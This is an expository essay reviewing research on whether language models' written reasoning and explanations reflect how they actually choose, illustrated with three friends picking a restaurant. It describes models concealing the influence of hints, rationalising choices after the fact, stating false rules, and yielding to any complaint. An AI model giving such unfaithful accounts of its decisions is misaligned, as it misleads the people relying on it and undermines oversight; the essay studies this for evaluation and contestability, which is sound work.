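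Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave hints to models trained to reason at length before answering. The share of samples in which the models disclosed that they had used a hint was often below 20%. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) cite this result as background in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. If disclosure were that rare in group choices, Chloe could infer almost nothing from a rationale that didn't mention that Ana had typed the request. The order of the restaurants and the names of the members would be natural cues to test in the same way.

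### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues looked for the answer inside the model before it had written any reasoning. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms, deciding whether a conclusion followed from given premises, judging whether an action was socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

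The researchers first took 50 correct answers for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or with an edited version that implied the opposite answer. They then turned to the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, and averaged them separately over the examples that went on to end in "yes" and in "no". The difference between the two averages,

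$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}},$$

gives a direction, and the more closely a new example's activations point along it, the more likely a "yes". The AUC in the table is the chance that this probe scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The figures are averages over the five models.

| | Anachronisms | Logic | Social | Sport |
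|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | 1.2 | 9.7 | −0.2 | 9.4 |
| AUC before any reasoning | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Answers changed by removing the reasoning | 7% | 6% | 1% | 24% |
| Answers changed by misleading reasoning | 68% | 32% | 18% | 36% |

Cox and colleagues used a probe to predict models' answers before the models wrote any reasoning, and its predictions were almost perfect on anachronisms and social judgements. They conclude that models often settle on an answer before they reason. Even so, misleading reasoning changed about two-thirds of the answers on anachronisms.

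They explain the weaker result on logic by suggesting that the models work out those answers while they write. The figures only partly support this, since reasoning helped almost as much on sport, where the probe did well, and removing it changed few of the logic answers. The answer may sometimes have been present before the models began writing, in a form the probe couldn't find.

The equivalent test for a rating table would be to look for W in the activations before the model writes its rationale. Finding W there would suggest that the written count of first choices didn't produce the choice. The rationale could still be faithful if the model had counted the first choices internally.

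Cox and colleagues next checked whether the direction affects the answer or is only correlated with it. At every step as the model wrote, they added the direction to its activations or subtracted it. This flipped answers more often than equally large changes in random directions, most clearly in the two largest models. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the wrong answer that this implied. Another wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

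These flips are weaker evidence than they first appear. GPT-5-mini labelled the reasoning behind the flipped answers, and Cox and colleagues checked the consistency of a random sample of 200. In that sample, 47 replies supported the wrong answer with false premises, 40 had true premises that didn't support it, and 108 had both faults. More than half were therefore incoherent, so strong steering might simply have damaged the models' reasoning. The steering also continued while the models wrote their final answers, so it may have acted partly on the answers directly, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge.

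Steering would be harder to detect in a group choice than in these tasks. Each task has a right answer, so defending a wrong one takes a false premise or a bad inference. In Ana, Ben and Chloe's table, there is a true reason to pick any of the restaurants. If someone steered a model from W to Y, the model could write that nobody rated Y below 5, which is true. Only someone who had seen the model pick W from the same ratings could tell that its choice had changed.

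Models trained to reason at length may behave differently. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. They suspect that these models make more of the decision in the written text. If so, the written reasoning would be a better guide to how a model chose for a group, but the evidence comes from one model and one method of steering.

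### Reasoning that someone has tampered with

*RFEval* (2026) tests reasoning models by altering their reasoning and checking whether they follow the altered version, openly correct it or silently ignore it.

In an invented group version of this test, a model is applying ADD to the friends' table, and the tester inserts "W's total is 21" into its working. The true totals are 17 for W and 18 for X. If the model picks W, it is following its written reasoning, including the mistake. If it writes that W's total is really 17 and picks X, it has corrected the mistake where the friends can see it. *RFEval* treats both kinds of response as faithful. If the model leaves the false total in place and picks X anyway, the text no longer explains the choice, even though X is the right answer under ADD.

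A known answer also affects reasoning that nobody has tampered with. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied models that receive a question and its answer and write the reasoning to connect them, which developers use as training data. They measured how much the visible answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token. With $Q$ for the question, $A$ for the answer and $R_{<t}$ for the reasoning before token $t$, the measure is the average over the whole text of

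$$H(\,\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\,\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction. A large value means that the answer was steering the text as the model wrote it.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made its reasoning share fewer words with the answer but depend more on it by this measure. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. When a prompt asks for the recommendation first, a model that has recommended W is in a similar position as it writes its rationale. Asking it to explain "without simply defending your choice" might produce a rationale that only looks more independent.

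### Reasoning that promises one thing before the model does another

A model could also write that it will protect the least happy member and then choose W, which Chloe rated 1. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, looked for this kind of contradiction when models summarised documents. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents that presented a claim as the finding of a large study. One document in each pair contained a claim that models tend to accept, and the other contained a conflicting claim, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The models had to report what the document said, whether or not it was true.

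Another language model classified the reasoning that three models wrote before summarising the conflicting documents. The table shows four of the seven categories, followed by the share of summaries judged faithful in a separate round of labelling.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reasoning, claim reported | 17.6% | 74.3% | 81.3% |
| Argues that the source can't be trusted, so doesn't report the claim | 65.1% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
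| Alters the claim without discussing it | 3.2% | 13.4% | 7.8% |
| Commits to reporting the claim, then doesn't | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Summary judged faithful | 10.3% | 77.2% | 71.6% |

The rate of open contradiction never exceeded 0.4% for any of the three models, with or without a general instruction to be a helpful assistant. Zahraei and colleagues find this conditionally reassuring, because a model that reasons explicitly towards a faithful summary almost always seems to write one.

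The near-zero figure may be too low. The researchers told the labelling model to judge the reasoning without considering whether the summary was faithful, even though this category depends on the summary's faithfulness. DeepSeek-V3's results are also inconsistent. The labels put 81.3% of its replies in the category for faithful reasoning and output, but only 71.6% of its summaries counted as faithful. So in at least 9.7% of replies, the labelling model accepted the reasoning but rejected the summary that followed. That reasoning may have been neutral, with no commitment to a faithful summary, but a reader relying on it would still have been misled.

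The more common failures have plausible counterparts in group choice. A model could reason that Chloe's 10 for Z looks exaggerated, discount it and pick W. Anyone who saw that reasoning could object, but the friends might see only "most of you wanted it". Or the reasoning could cover how to word the recommendation and never mention how to combine the ratings, much as GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes discussed a document's structure while the claim changed. These are only analogies, since a group choice without a fixed rule has no equivalent of the source that a summary can be checked against.

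### Comparing mentions with influence

If a test only counts how often a model admits to using a cue, a model that mentioned every cue in every explanation would get a perfect score, even if many of the cues made no difference to its answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that also counts these false mentions. The researchers added a word or phrase to each question and recorded whether the answer changed (influence) and whether the new explanation mentioned the addition (mention). The score is the correlation between influence and mention across a set of questions.

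In an invented example of choosing for a group, a tester adds "Ben is paying" to 100 requests, which changes the choice in 20 of them. The explanation mentions that Ben is paying in 10 of those 20 cases and in 10 of the other 80.

| Invented example | Mentions that Ben is paying | Doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changed | 10 | 10 |
| Choice stayed the same | 10 | 70 |

The correlation is the product of the two cells where influence and mention agree, minus the product of the two where they disagree, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

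$$\phi = \frac{10 \times 70 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 20 \times 80}} = \frac{600}{1600} = 0.375.$$

If the model had instead mentioned Ben paying in 40 of the 80 unchanged cases, it would still have mentioned the payment in half of the cases where it changed the choice, but the correlation would be 0. Its mentions would then not indicate whether the payment had mattered.

The original example's score of 0.375 is above zero, but it doesn't help Chloe much. There is a 50% chance that Ben's paying changed the choice when the rationale mentions this fact, and still a 12.5% chance (10 in 80) when it doesn't.

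The correlation also depends on how often the cue changes the choice. If the cue had changed half of the choices, the same rates of mention would give a correlation of about 0.40, so scores from different experiments aren't directly comparable. Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that the additions changed half of the answers.

*Position* (2026) describes running the check in reverse, by changing the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too. If the model's stated reason was that Ben was paying, the tester would delete that detail and see whether the model chose a different restaurant.

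### Training models to mention what mattered

Cheah and colleagues also used the measure to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an addition that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. Some additions were single words, such as "secretly" in a story about someone staying late at the office. Others were opinions in favour of a wrong answer, such as a teacher's or a friend's.

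| Correlation before and after training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions, familiar kinds of question | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 0.61 |
| Opinions, new kinds of question | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
| Single words, familiar kinds of question | 0.05 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.40 |
| Single words, new kinds of question | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Before training, the models' explanations gave almost no indication of whether an added opinion had swayed them. After training, they indicated this fairly well, and Qwen's improvement carried over fully to new kinds of question. For added single words, the improvement largely disappeared on new questions. Training on opinions also did little to improve explanations about single words, and vice versa. The largest such gain was Llama's rise from −0.07 to 0.11 on single words in new kinds of question, after training on opinions. A model that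 learned to disclose a friend's opinion might therefore still not mention the influence of the order of the restaurants.

In this training, the researchers put the model's answer into the prompt before it wrote its explanation, so every explanation came after the choice. The models still learned to report influences more accurately.

Cheah and colleagues trained other copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their decision. These copies got better at detecting influences but still didn't mention them in their explanations. So Chloe might sometimes learn more by asking "Did it matter that Ben is paying?" than by reading the rationale.

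Some of the gains may not reflect better disclosure. Before training, the researchers recorded which additions changed the answers. They didn't update these records, although training can alter a model's decisions, and they acknowledge that the decisions may have come to match the old records more closely. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they detected no influence, which lowers the risk of a false mention but gives readers less information.

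### When a failed test doesn't mean a false reason

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It examines the usual test, which adds a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" B and scores only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.

In the restaurant example, if a model is told that Ben is paying, it might drop ADD and use majority rule, which would change its choice from X to W. The rationale "Most of you ranked it first" would then state the rule faithfully but omit why the model used it. The test would count this as a failure. It would be fairer to call the rationale incomplete, though Chloe might care more about the omitted reason than about the rule.

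Scoring only the switches can also favor a model that leaves the hint's influence undisclosed in more choices. For example, a hint might change 5 of 100 choices for one model and 60 of 100 for another. If the first model never mentions the hint and the second mentions it in half of its changed choices, the second has the higher disclosure rate (50% against 0%) but also more choices with an undisclosed influence (30 against 5).

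Another objection is that a model's choice may change for reasons unrelated to what the edit was meant to test. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests depend on a stability that language models lack. The same prompt can produce different answers, and a change as small as a missing comma can also alter the answer. In Du's audit, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice in 20.4% of identical repeats, so the 20 changes in the invented example might have had nothing to do with Ben paying. In that case, it would have been correct for the explanation to leave out the payment.

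A better test would repeat each version of the request and include one with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "Ben is wearing a hat", to show how much any extra sentence changes the choices. Cheah and colleagues removed random variation by having the models always give their most likely output, but this doesn't remove the models' sensitivity to wording.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation can also change the decision being explained. In an extreme case from the summarising study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 66.7% of the conflicting documents faithfully when asked only for a summary, but 10.3% when told to reason first. Its reasoning would be a poor guide to what it did when asked only for a summary. Likewise, when a group asks a model for an explanation, that explanation can at best account for the choice the model made when asked to explain.

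Reasoning is harder to fake when the model needs it to reach the answer. Gemma 2 9B got 65.4% of the logic problems right without written reasoning and 89.6% with it, so the text must have contributed to many of the correct answers. A capable model may be able to choose from twelve ratings without writing anything down first. A table with hundreds of ratings would give a stronger test, because if a model could find the highest total only by writing out the sums, we would have good reason to think it used them.

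That would still leave the choice of rule unexplained. A model might start with a preference for X, select ADD because it supports X, and then actually add up every column. Removing or altering the sums would change its answer, so the working would pass the test even though the preference came first. A tester could check for this by rearranging the ratings so that ADD picks W and majority rule picks X. If the model then switched to majority rule and still chose X, across many repeats and many such tables, it would be selecting its rule to fit its choice.

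## Studies of what group members get from explanations

Even a rationale that names the real rule is worth giving only if it helps the people who read it. Researchers have studied what readers gain by using conventional group recommenders, in which ordinary code applies a rule and a template supplies a sentence about it. Because the system is built so that the sentence refers to the right rule, these studies show what people get from a rationale under favourable conditions.

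However, the participants read the ratings of an invented group they did not belong to, so "satisfaction" here means their estimate of how satisfied the friends would be.

### Five rules, three restaurants

*Towards Social Choice-based Explanations in Group Recommender Systems* (Tran, Atas and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the usual wordings. The explanation for ADD is that the restaurant has the highest total rating, and for least misery it is that nobody in the group has a real problem with the restaurant. Later researchers reused these sentences, along with an example in which four friends rate three restaurants from 1 to 5.

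| | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo | Sum | Lowest rating | Rules that choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 2 | Least misery |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 | ADD, approval voting, majority |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | Most pleasure |

Approval voting has a threshold of 3 here, and "majority" goes by each restaurant's most common rating.

The sentence for least misery shows that a program can apply a rule correctly and still describe it badly. The rule did choose A, but Alex and Anna rated A only 2 out of 5 and might well have a problem with it. The sentence also doesn't mention lowest ratings, so a reader has to guess the rule.

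### Perceived fairness, consensus and satisfaction

Tran and colleagues found that explanations based on the preferences of all the members, or of most of them, did best on perceived fairness, consensus (whether the group would agree) and satisfaction. In a more detailed journal article by the same team, *Social Choice-based Explanations*, Tran, Atas and colleagues asked 135 staff and students at universities in Austria and Vietnam to act as consultants and rate six explanations each. Among the basic explanations, the one for most pleasure scored significantly worse than the other four on all three measures. Those for ADD, approval voting and majority didn't differ significantly from one another.

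These results may reflect the restaurants rather than the explanations. The three explanations that scored alike were all for recommending B, and the one that scored badly was for recommending C, which three of the four friends rated 1. Nobody rated a recommendation that came without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

In *Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations* (2021), Barile, Najafian and colleagues showed 399 people the same example, each with a recommendation from one of the five rules. Some people got no explanation, some got the basic sentence, and some got a detailed version with the relevant ratings. For least misery, the detailed version claimed that nobody had a real problem, then immediately mentioned Alex's and Anna's ratings of 2. Participants then rated the recommendation itself.

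The researchers measured the effects of the rule and the explanation with partial eta squared,

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}},$$

where $SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation that no factor accounts for. The figure for the rule was 0.27 for fairness, 0.29 for consensus and 0.34 for satisfaction. For the explanation, it was 0.00 on all three.

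"The rule" is a slightly misleading name for the first factor, because without an explanation, people in the ADD, approval voting and majority conditions all read the same bare recommendation of B. The most pleasure rule scored below every other rule on all three measures. The only other significant differences were that people considered least misery fairer than approval voting and majority. Whether the friends would end up at C probably mattered most.

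Barile and colleagues suspected that the example was too simple for an explanation to help. *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation* (Barile, Draws and colleagues, 2023) added a second study with 288 participants. It used groups of five people and a set of ten restaurants, three of which the group had already visited. Each participant saw a like-minded group, a divided one, one with two camps and one with a single dissenter. The best rule depended on the group. For example, the "most pleasure" rule was one of the best for like-minded groups but the worst for groups with a dissenter.

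The basic explanation again made no significant difference to any of the three measures. Its effect on perceived fairness may have varied with the kind of group (p = 0.005), but this result missed the threshold of 0.003, which the researchers had set because they were testing 15 hypotheses.

One added sentence did seem to help. In their journal article, Tran and colleagues also tested explanations with a statement that the choice favoured someone who had lost out in previous decisions. Adding this to the explanation for most pleasure raised its perceived fairness (p = 0.013). But most pleasure ignores past decisions. It picked C because Alex rated C 5, and would have done so even if Alex had got the best restaurant every month. The published example contains no record of earlier dinners, so participants could not check the claim.

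This is weak evidence, because the researchers made 20 such comparisons and a similar sentence lowered the perceived consensus of the explanation for ADD. Still, it was the only wording change in these studies that significantly raised perceived fairness, and the sentence cited something that had played no part in the choice.

### Predicting what the rule will do

An explanation could also help people understand a choice without making it seem fairer. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 271 people. The researchers assigned each person to ADD, least misery or approval voting, and to one of three formats: no explanation, the standard sentence, or the sentence with a bar chart of the ratings. Every group had five members, one of whom disagreed with the rest.

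Participants first practised on six groups. For each group, they picked a restaurant, saw the system's recommendation and its explanation, if there was one, and picked again. They then did six tasks on new groups. In two they predicted the recommendation, in two they said which change would alter a recommendation, and in two they said whether a recommendation was correct. Participants also rated how well they understood the system and could predict its behaviour.

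| Tasks answered correctly | No explanation | Sentence | Sentence and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the recommendation | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| Find the change that alters it | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Judge whether it is correct | 82% | 91% | 84% |

People got 72% of the tasks right overall, so most could apply the rule at least some of the time. The explanations made no significant difference to their scores or to how well they thought they understood the system.

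The rule did make a difference. Compared with people given approval voting, those given least misery did better on the tasks, and those given ADD were more confident that they understood. Confidence fell after people tried the tasks, which suggests that some had overestimated what they knew.

These results are consistent with a modest benefit. Averaged over the three kinds of task, people who read the sentence scored about 6 percentage points higher than those with no explanation. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores gives a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 14 points. The largest gap was in judging whether a recommendation was correct (91% against 82%), but this is weak evidence because the table allows nine comparisons between formats, and one could look large by chance. People who saw the same sentence with a chart also scored only 84% on that task.

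The people without an explanation could also work out the rule themselves, because they had seen the ratings and the system's choice for six groups. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that participants found this information good enough and disregarded the explanations. Three friends who ask a chatbot for one restaurant haven't seen six earlier choices, so they might learn more from an explanation than these participants did.

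The hardest task was finding the change that would alter a recommendation. People got about half of these right, compared with at most a quarter expected from guessing, and spent nearly two minutes on each. Judging whether a recommendation was correct took them less than 40 seconds on average. So someone who can check a total may still struggle to work out which rating would have to change for the group to get a different recommendation.

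At the end, participants also explained in their own words how the system had reached one of its recommendations. Those answers could show how many people had identified the rule, but the published results don't include them.

### Letting a model choose the rule

In these experiments, one fixed rule produced each recommendation. Waterschoot and colleagues also tested the system from *Consensus vs. Dissent*, in which a language model chooses among the results of six rules. Each of 284 people saw recommendations produced by one of the six rules or selected by the model.

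On a scale from −3 to 3, the model's selections averaged 0.82 for fairness and 0.81 for consensus, the highest scores of the seven options. For satisfaction they averaged 0.68, just behind a rule under which members take turns choosing (0.70). The leads were small, since taking turns scored 0.61 for fairness and ADD scored 0.76 for consensus. Only about 40 people rated each option. The overall differences between the seven options were statistically significant for consensus but not for fairness or satisfaction.

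The paper doesn't mention showing these participants an explanation or checking whether a rationale matched a choice. The study therefore measured how people judged the recommendations, not whether anyone would have understood or believed the model's reasons for preferring one rule's result.

Those reasons would need a separate check, because the model learned from justifications that a larger model had written for people's scores, about six for each of 890 sets. If the system showed its reasoning to a group, the members would read text modelled on the larger model's guesses at why people had liked or disliked a recommendation.

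### Personal reasons for impersonal choices

Studies of recommendations to individuals suggest how a fluent explanation can misrepresent a choice. In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Oshchepkov and Tommasel compared fixed templates with explanations written by language models. Two of their recommenders used each person's history, while a third ignored it and suggested the most popular items overall.

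GPT-4.1-mini scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy. The table shows the average scores for the explanations that the same model wrote when it had the person's profile and history.

| | Template | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Songs chosen from the person's history | 3.71–3.75 | 4.25–4.51 |
| Films chosen from the person's history | 3.71–3.76 | 4.15–4.39 |
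| Most popular songs | 1.93 | 4.05–4.18 |
| Most popular films | 2.34 | 4.03–4.18 |

Suggestions that ignored the person scored almost as well as those based on the person's history when a model wrote the explanation. For the most popular songs, the template could only give popularity as the reason, which was the real one. The judge gave these templates an average of 1.01 for transparency, almost the lowest possible score. It gave the model's explanations 3.40 to 3.71, though they could link a song to the person's tastes when those tastes had played no part in the choice. The "accuracy" score did not reveal this problem because it measured consistency with the person's known preferences, not with how the system chose the song.

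A model choosing for a group could do the same. It could pick the most popular restaurant in town without using anyone's ratings, then mention that Ana and Ben both love noodles.

All these scores came from a language model judging its own writing, so they may partly reflect a bias toward its own style. There is some evidence that people are no harder to impress. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025), a position paper, cites an online experiment by Danry and colleagues, which found that inaccurate explanations written by a language model can persuade people more than accurate ones. Maes and colleagues apply this to recommendations for individuals, who often can't see how a system works. Three friends who can see all their ratings could at least check an explanation against them.

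### Noticing a false reason

None of the group studies described here gave participants a false account of the rule, so they don't show whether people would notice one. The closest evidence comes from the task in which people judged whether a recommendation was correct. They were right 82% to 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone with this skill could catch a model that picks W for Ana, Ben and Chloe and falsely claims that W has the highest total.

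But the participants had practised on a system that always used the same rule, and the researchers then asked them to look for mistakes. In a group chat, members see the choice and the reason together, and nobody asks whether the two match. People may also be less willing to check when they like the restaurant.

The task also tested only whether participants could spot wrong choices. If a model picked W just because of its place in the list but cited majority rule, a participant who judged the choice correct would get full marks and still believe a false reason.

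A direct test could use conflict profiles on which code picks the least misery winner. Some participants would read that the restaurant had the highest total, and others would read an accurate description of least misery. The test needs both explanations because someone who rejected every explanation would catch all the false ones. If people rejected 60% of the false explanations and 50% of the true ones, they would barely be telling them apart. Some participants should get only a comment box, with no question about whether the explanation is true, to show how often people notice a false explanation unprompted.

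The wording of the false reason would also matter, because anyone could refute a false claim about the highest total by adding up the ratings, but the standard sentence for least misery is too vague to refute that way.

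## Contesting a group choice when the stated reason is false

Catching a false reason helps Chloe only if she can then get the choice changed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) explains that someone who contests a decision believes it was wrong. This differs from "recourse", in which a person accepts that the decision was correct and looks for something to change to get a better one.

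To contest a choice of restaurant, Chloe has to learn which rule the aggregator used, check whether it applied that rule correctly, object to the rule or its application, and get a new decision that responds to her objection. A false rationale can make any of these steps fail, as these invented cases show.

| Choice | What produced it | Claimed rule | Winner under the claimed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
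| W | W came first in the list | Majority rule | W |
| W | W came first in the list | Least misery | Y |
| X | X had the highest total | Least misery | Y |

If the aggregator picks W for its place in the list but gives majority rule as the reason, Chloe learns the wrong rule, and her check appears to confirm it. She might then object that majority rule ignores how much she dislikes W. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't address W's position in the list, which decided the choice, and position could decide it again next week. If the aggregator gives least misery as the reason instead, her check shows that the reason is false, but she still doesn't know why W won.

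### When the ratings are private

If everyone can see the ratings, it takes seconds to refute "least misery" as the reason for choosing W, because W's lowest rating is Chloe's own 1 and Y's lowest is 5.

If each friend can see only their own ratings, Chloe can't refute the stated reason. She knows that W's lowest rating is at most 1, but Ana or Ben may have rated every alternative 1 or lower. For example, all four restaurants could tie if Ben had given X, Y and Z a 1 each, and W could win outright if he had given them 0.

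Chloe would still have good reason to be suspicious. Given her ratings, if Ana's and Ben's were random whole numbers from 0 to 10, W would win or tie under least misery only about 3% of the time. But friends don't rate restaurants at random, and Ben might really dislike three of them. Chloe therefore has grounds to ask for the ratings, but no proof that the reason is false.

A more specific claim would be easier to refute. If the aggregator had written that nobody rated W below 5, Chloe could have disproved it with her own rating alone. Ana and Ben couldn't have, because they both gave W an 8.

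### An objection to a rule that didn't decide

Suppose everyone can see the ratings, and the aggregator picks X for its total but says it used least misery. Chloe, who would rather go to Y, correctly points out that Y's lowest rating is 5 and X's is 4. But the lowest ratings had no effect on the choice, so the aggregator can admit the mistake, keep X and explain that X has the highest total.

The new reason is the real one, but Chloe can't know that, because the aggregator gave the false one just as confidently. If she objects to using totals, it can correctly reply that nobody rated X below 4, or that two of the three friends prefer X to Y, so she can keep winning arguments without changing the choice of restaurant.

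Acting on the false reason could even make things worse for Chloe. Suppose she remembers that X is noisy and lowers her rating of it from 4 to 2. Under least misery, Y would still win. Under the sum, X would drop to 16 and W would win with 17, so she would end up at the restaurant she rated 1. This is a small example of why Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

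### Getting a real second look

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look", which includes an impartial reconsideration and a remedy. In a group chat, the second look usually comes from the model that made the choice.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the model considered the objection. Du found that models sometimes change their choice when they receive the identical prompt again, so Chloe might get a new restaurant just by asking twice. The model might also give in to anyone who complains, since language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. If Chloe's complaint moves the choice from W to Y and Ana's moves it back, the model is following the latest message. The friends can test for this by making a false objection, such as that W has a higher lowest rating than Y, and seeing whether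 the model gives in to that too.

Chloe may also have to persuade her friends. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that when a machine only recommends and people make the final decision, contesting that decision also requires understanding how they used the recommendation. Ana and Ben can ignore the model, but they both like W, and a message that W is the fairest choice gives them a reason to stop the discussion.

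### Why a false reason may be better than none

If the aggregator picked W and gave no reason, Chloe could say only that she didn't want to go there. If it falsely claimed to have used least misery and the ratings were visible, she could show Ana and Ben that the claim was wrong, and they might then agree to reconsider. A choice can therefore be easier to contest when the stated reason is specific and false than when there is no reason, or only a true but vague one such as "it suits the group".

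The friends could also hold the aggregator to its stated rule. If it picks X by the sum but says it used least misery, they can insist on Y, the winner under least misery. Chloe's objection then works even though it addresses a rule the aggregator didn't use. On this view, the real problem in the earlier example was that the aggregator could replace its reason after losing the argument.

Herrewijnen and colleagues make a related case that people should evaluate models' explanations as arguments, rather than as accounts of how a model reached its answer. An argument can be good regardless of its maker's motives or methods. But they hold that the benefits of this approach depend on the explanations being faithful, so they would not defend a false account of the rule.

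### Justifying a choice after making it

Human committees also defend decisions after making them, and people often judge the defence by whether it supports the outcome. Social choice theorists have developed a precise version of this idea. In Cailloux and Endriss (2016), *Arguing about Voting Rules*, a program would lead a sceptical voter through a series of small steps, asking for agreement at each one. Their opening example has two voters with the same ranking and a third with the reverse ranking. Ana, Ben and Chloe fit this pattern exactly, so the argument carries over to their table:

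1. If Ana were choosing alone, W should win, because it is her favourite.
2. Ben and Chloe rank the restaurants in exactly opposite orders, so between the two of them, all four restaurants should tie.
3. If Ana joins them, her preference should break the tie, so W should win.

This argument supports W even if the model picked it for being first in the list. Chloe can also dispute its specific steps. She could reject the second, because her preferences and Ben's cancel out only if the strength of each preference doesn't matter. Their combined ratings are 9 for W, 11 for X, 10 for Y and 11 for Z, so W comes last.

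Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, set out when such an argument counts as a justification. They start from a set of principles, $A$, that the audience might accept. In simplified form, these principles justify W for a set of rankings $R$ if

$$\mathcal{I}(A) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad F(R) = \{W\} \ \text{ for every } F \in \mathcal{I}(A),$$

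where $\mathcal{I}(A)$ is the set of voting rules that satisfy all the principles. In other words, at least one rule satisfies the principles, and every rule that does so picks W. One principle is enough on the friends' table: if a majority prefers an option to each of its rivals, that option should win.

The same principles therefore can't justify two different outcomes for the same rankings. Any rule that satisfies them gives only one outcome, and both justifications would have to support it. An aggregator that commits to its principles can't defend both W to Ana and X to Chloe.

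Different principles can justify different outcomes, though. Suppose the friends agree to avoid anyone's last choice if some option is nobody's last choice. This rules out W, which Chloe ranks last, and Z, which Ana and Ben rank last. If they also agree to decide between the remaining options by majority, X beats Y two to one. Boixel and Endriss consider this a strength, since a group can use competing justifications to work out what it cares about.

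People can also audit a choice without knowing how anyone made it. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) presents a method for checking how much influence an outcome implies for each voter. The method is designed for committee elections but also works for a single winner. Each voter gets an imaginary budget. The winner costs 1, and only people who approve of it can pay. The supporters of any losing option must not have more than 1 left between them, or they could have bought that option.

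Suppose the friends approve of every restaurant they rated above 4. W then fits equal budgets of 0.5, with Ana and Ben paying for it and Chloe keeping her money. Z fits only unequal budgets, because Chloe would have to pay the full price of 1 herself, and Ana and Ben, who both approve of W, could have at most 1 between them. Choosing Z therefore implies that Chloe had at least as much influence as the other two combined. The friends could discover this even if the model's reason for choosing Z were false.

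But X and Y also fit equal budgets, so the audit would catch only a choice of Z. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that many explanations can fit the same outcome. Their method tests whether the result represents the voters fairly and can't show which rule produced it.

### What these justifications depend on

These methods need conditions that a group chat often lacks, such as visible preferences. According to *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), the methods it reviewed for justifying voting results reveal all the ballots. If Chloe can't see Ben's ranking, she can't confirm that it is the reverse of hers.

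The rule or principles also have to be exact. In an example from Boixel and Endriss, a committee running a professional society's election publishes the anonymised ballots and a justification that may rest on principles other than those behind the voting rule. Nobody is misled about what produced the result, because the society's statutes specify the rule and anyone can recompute the outcome. The justification is an additional argument for that outcome. In the restaurant example, the justification is the only information Chloe gets about how the aggregator chose.

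The aggregator also has to apply the same standard from one choice to the next. Boixel and Endriss's result means it can't use one set of principles to justify two outcomes for the same rankings, but it could still use different principles for different dinners. It could then always pick Ana's favourite and still give a sound justification each time, citing majority rule when Ben agrees with her and most pleasure when she gives the only 10.

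Even if there is a good argument for W, Chloe still needs to know what affected the choice if her complaint is that the aggregator ignored her ratings or favoured Ana for typing the request. The argument only addresses the complaint that W was a bad choice.

The model could avoid a false claim about why it chose W by writing "You could defend W because two of you ranked it first" instead of "I chose W because two of you ranked it first". The first statement is true however the model picked W. Maes and colleagues use "justifications" to mean plausible accounts that draw only on a recommender's output, and argue that these should be open about any uncertainty or approximation. With that openness, Chloe would at least know that she hadn't been told how the model chose.

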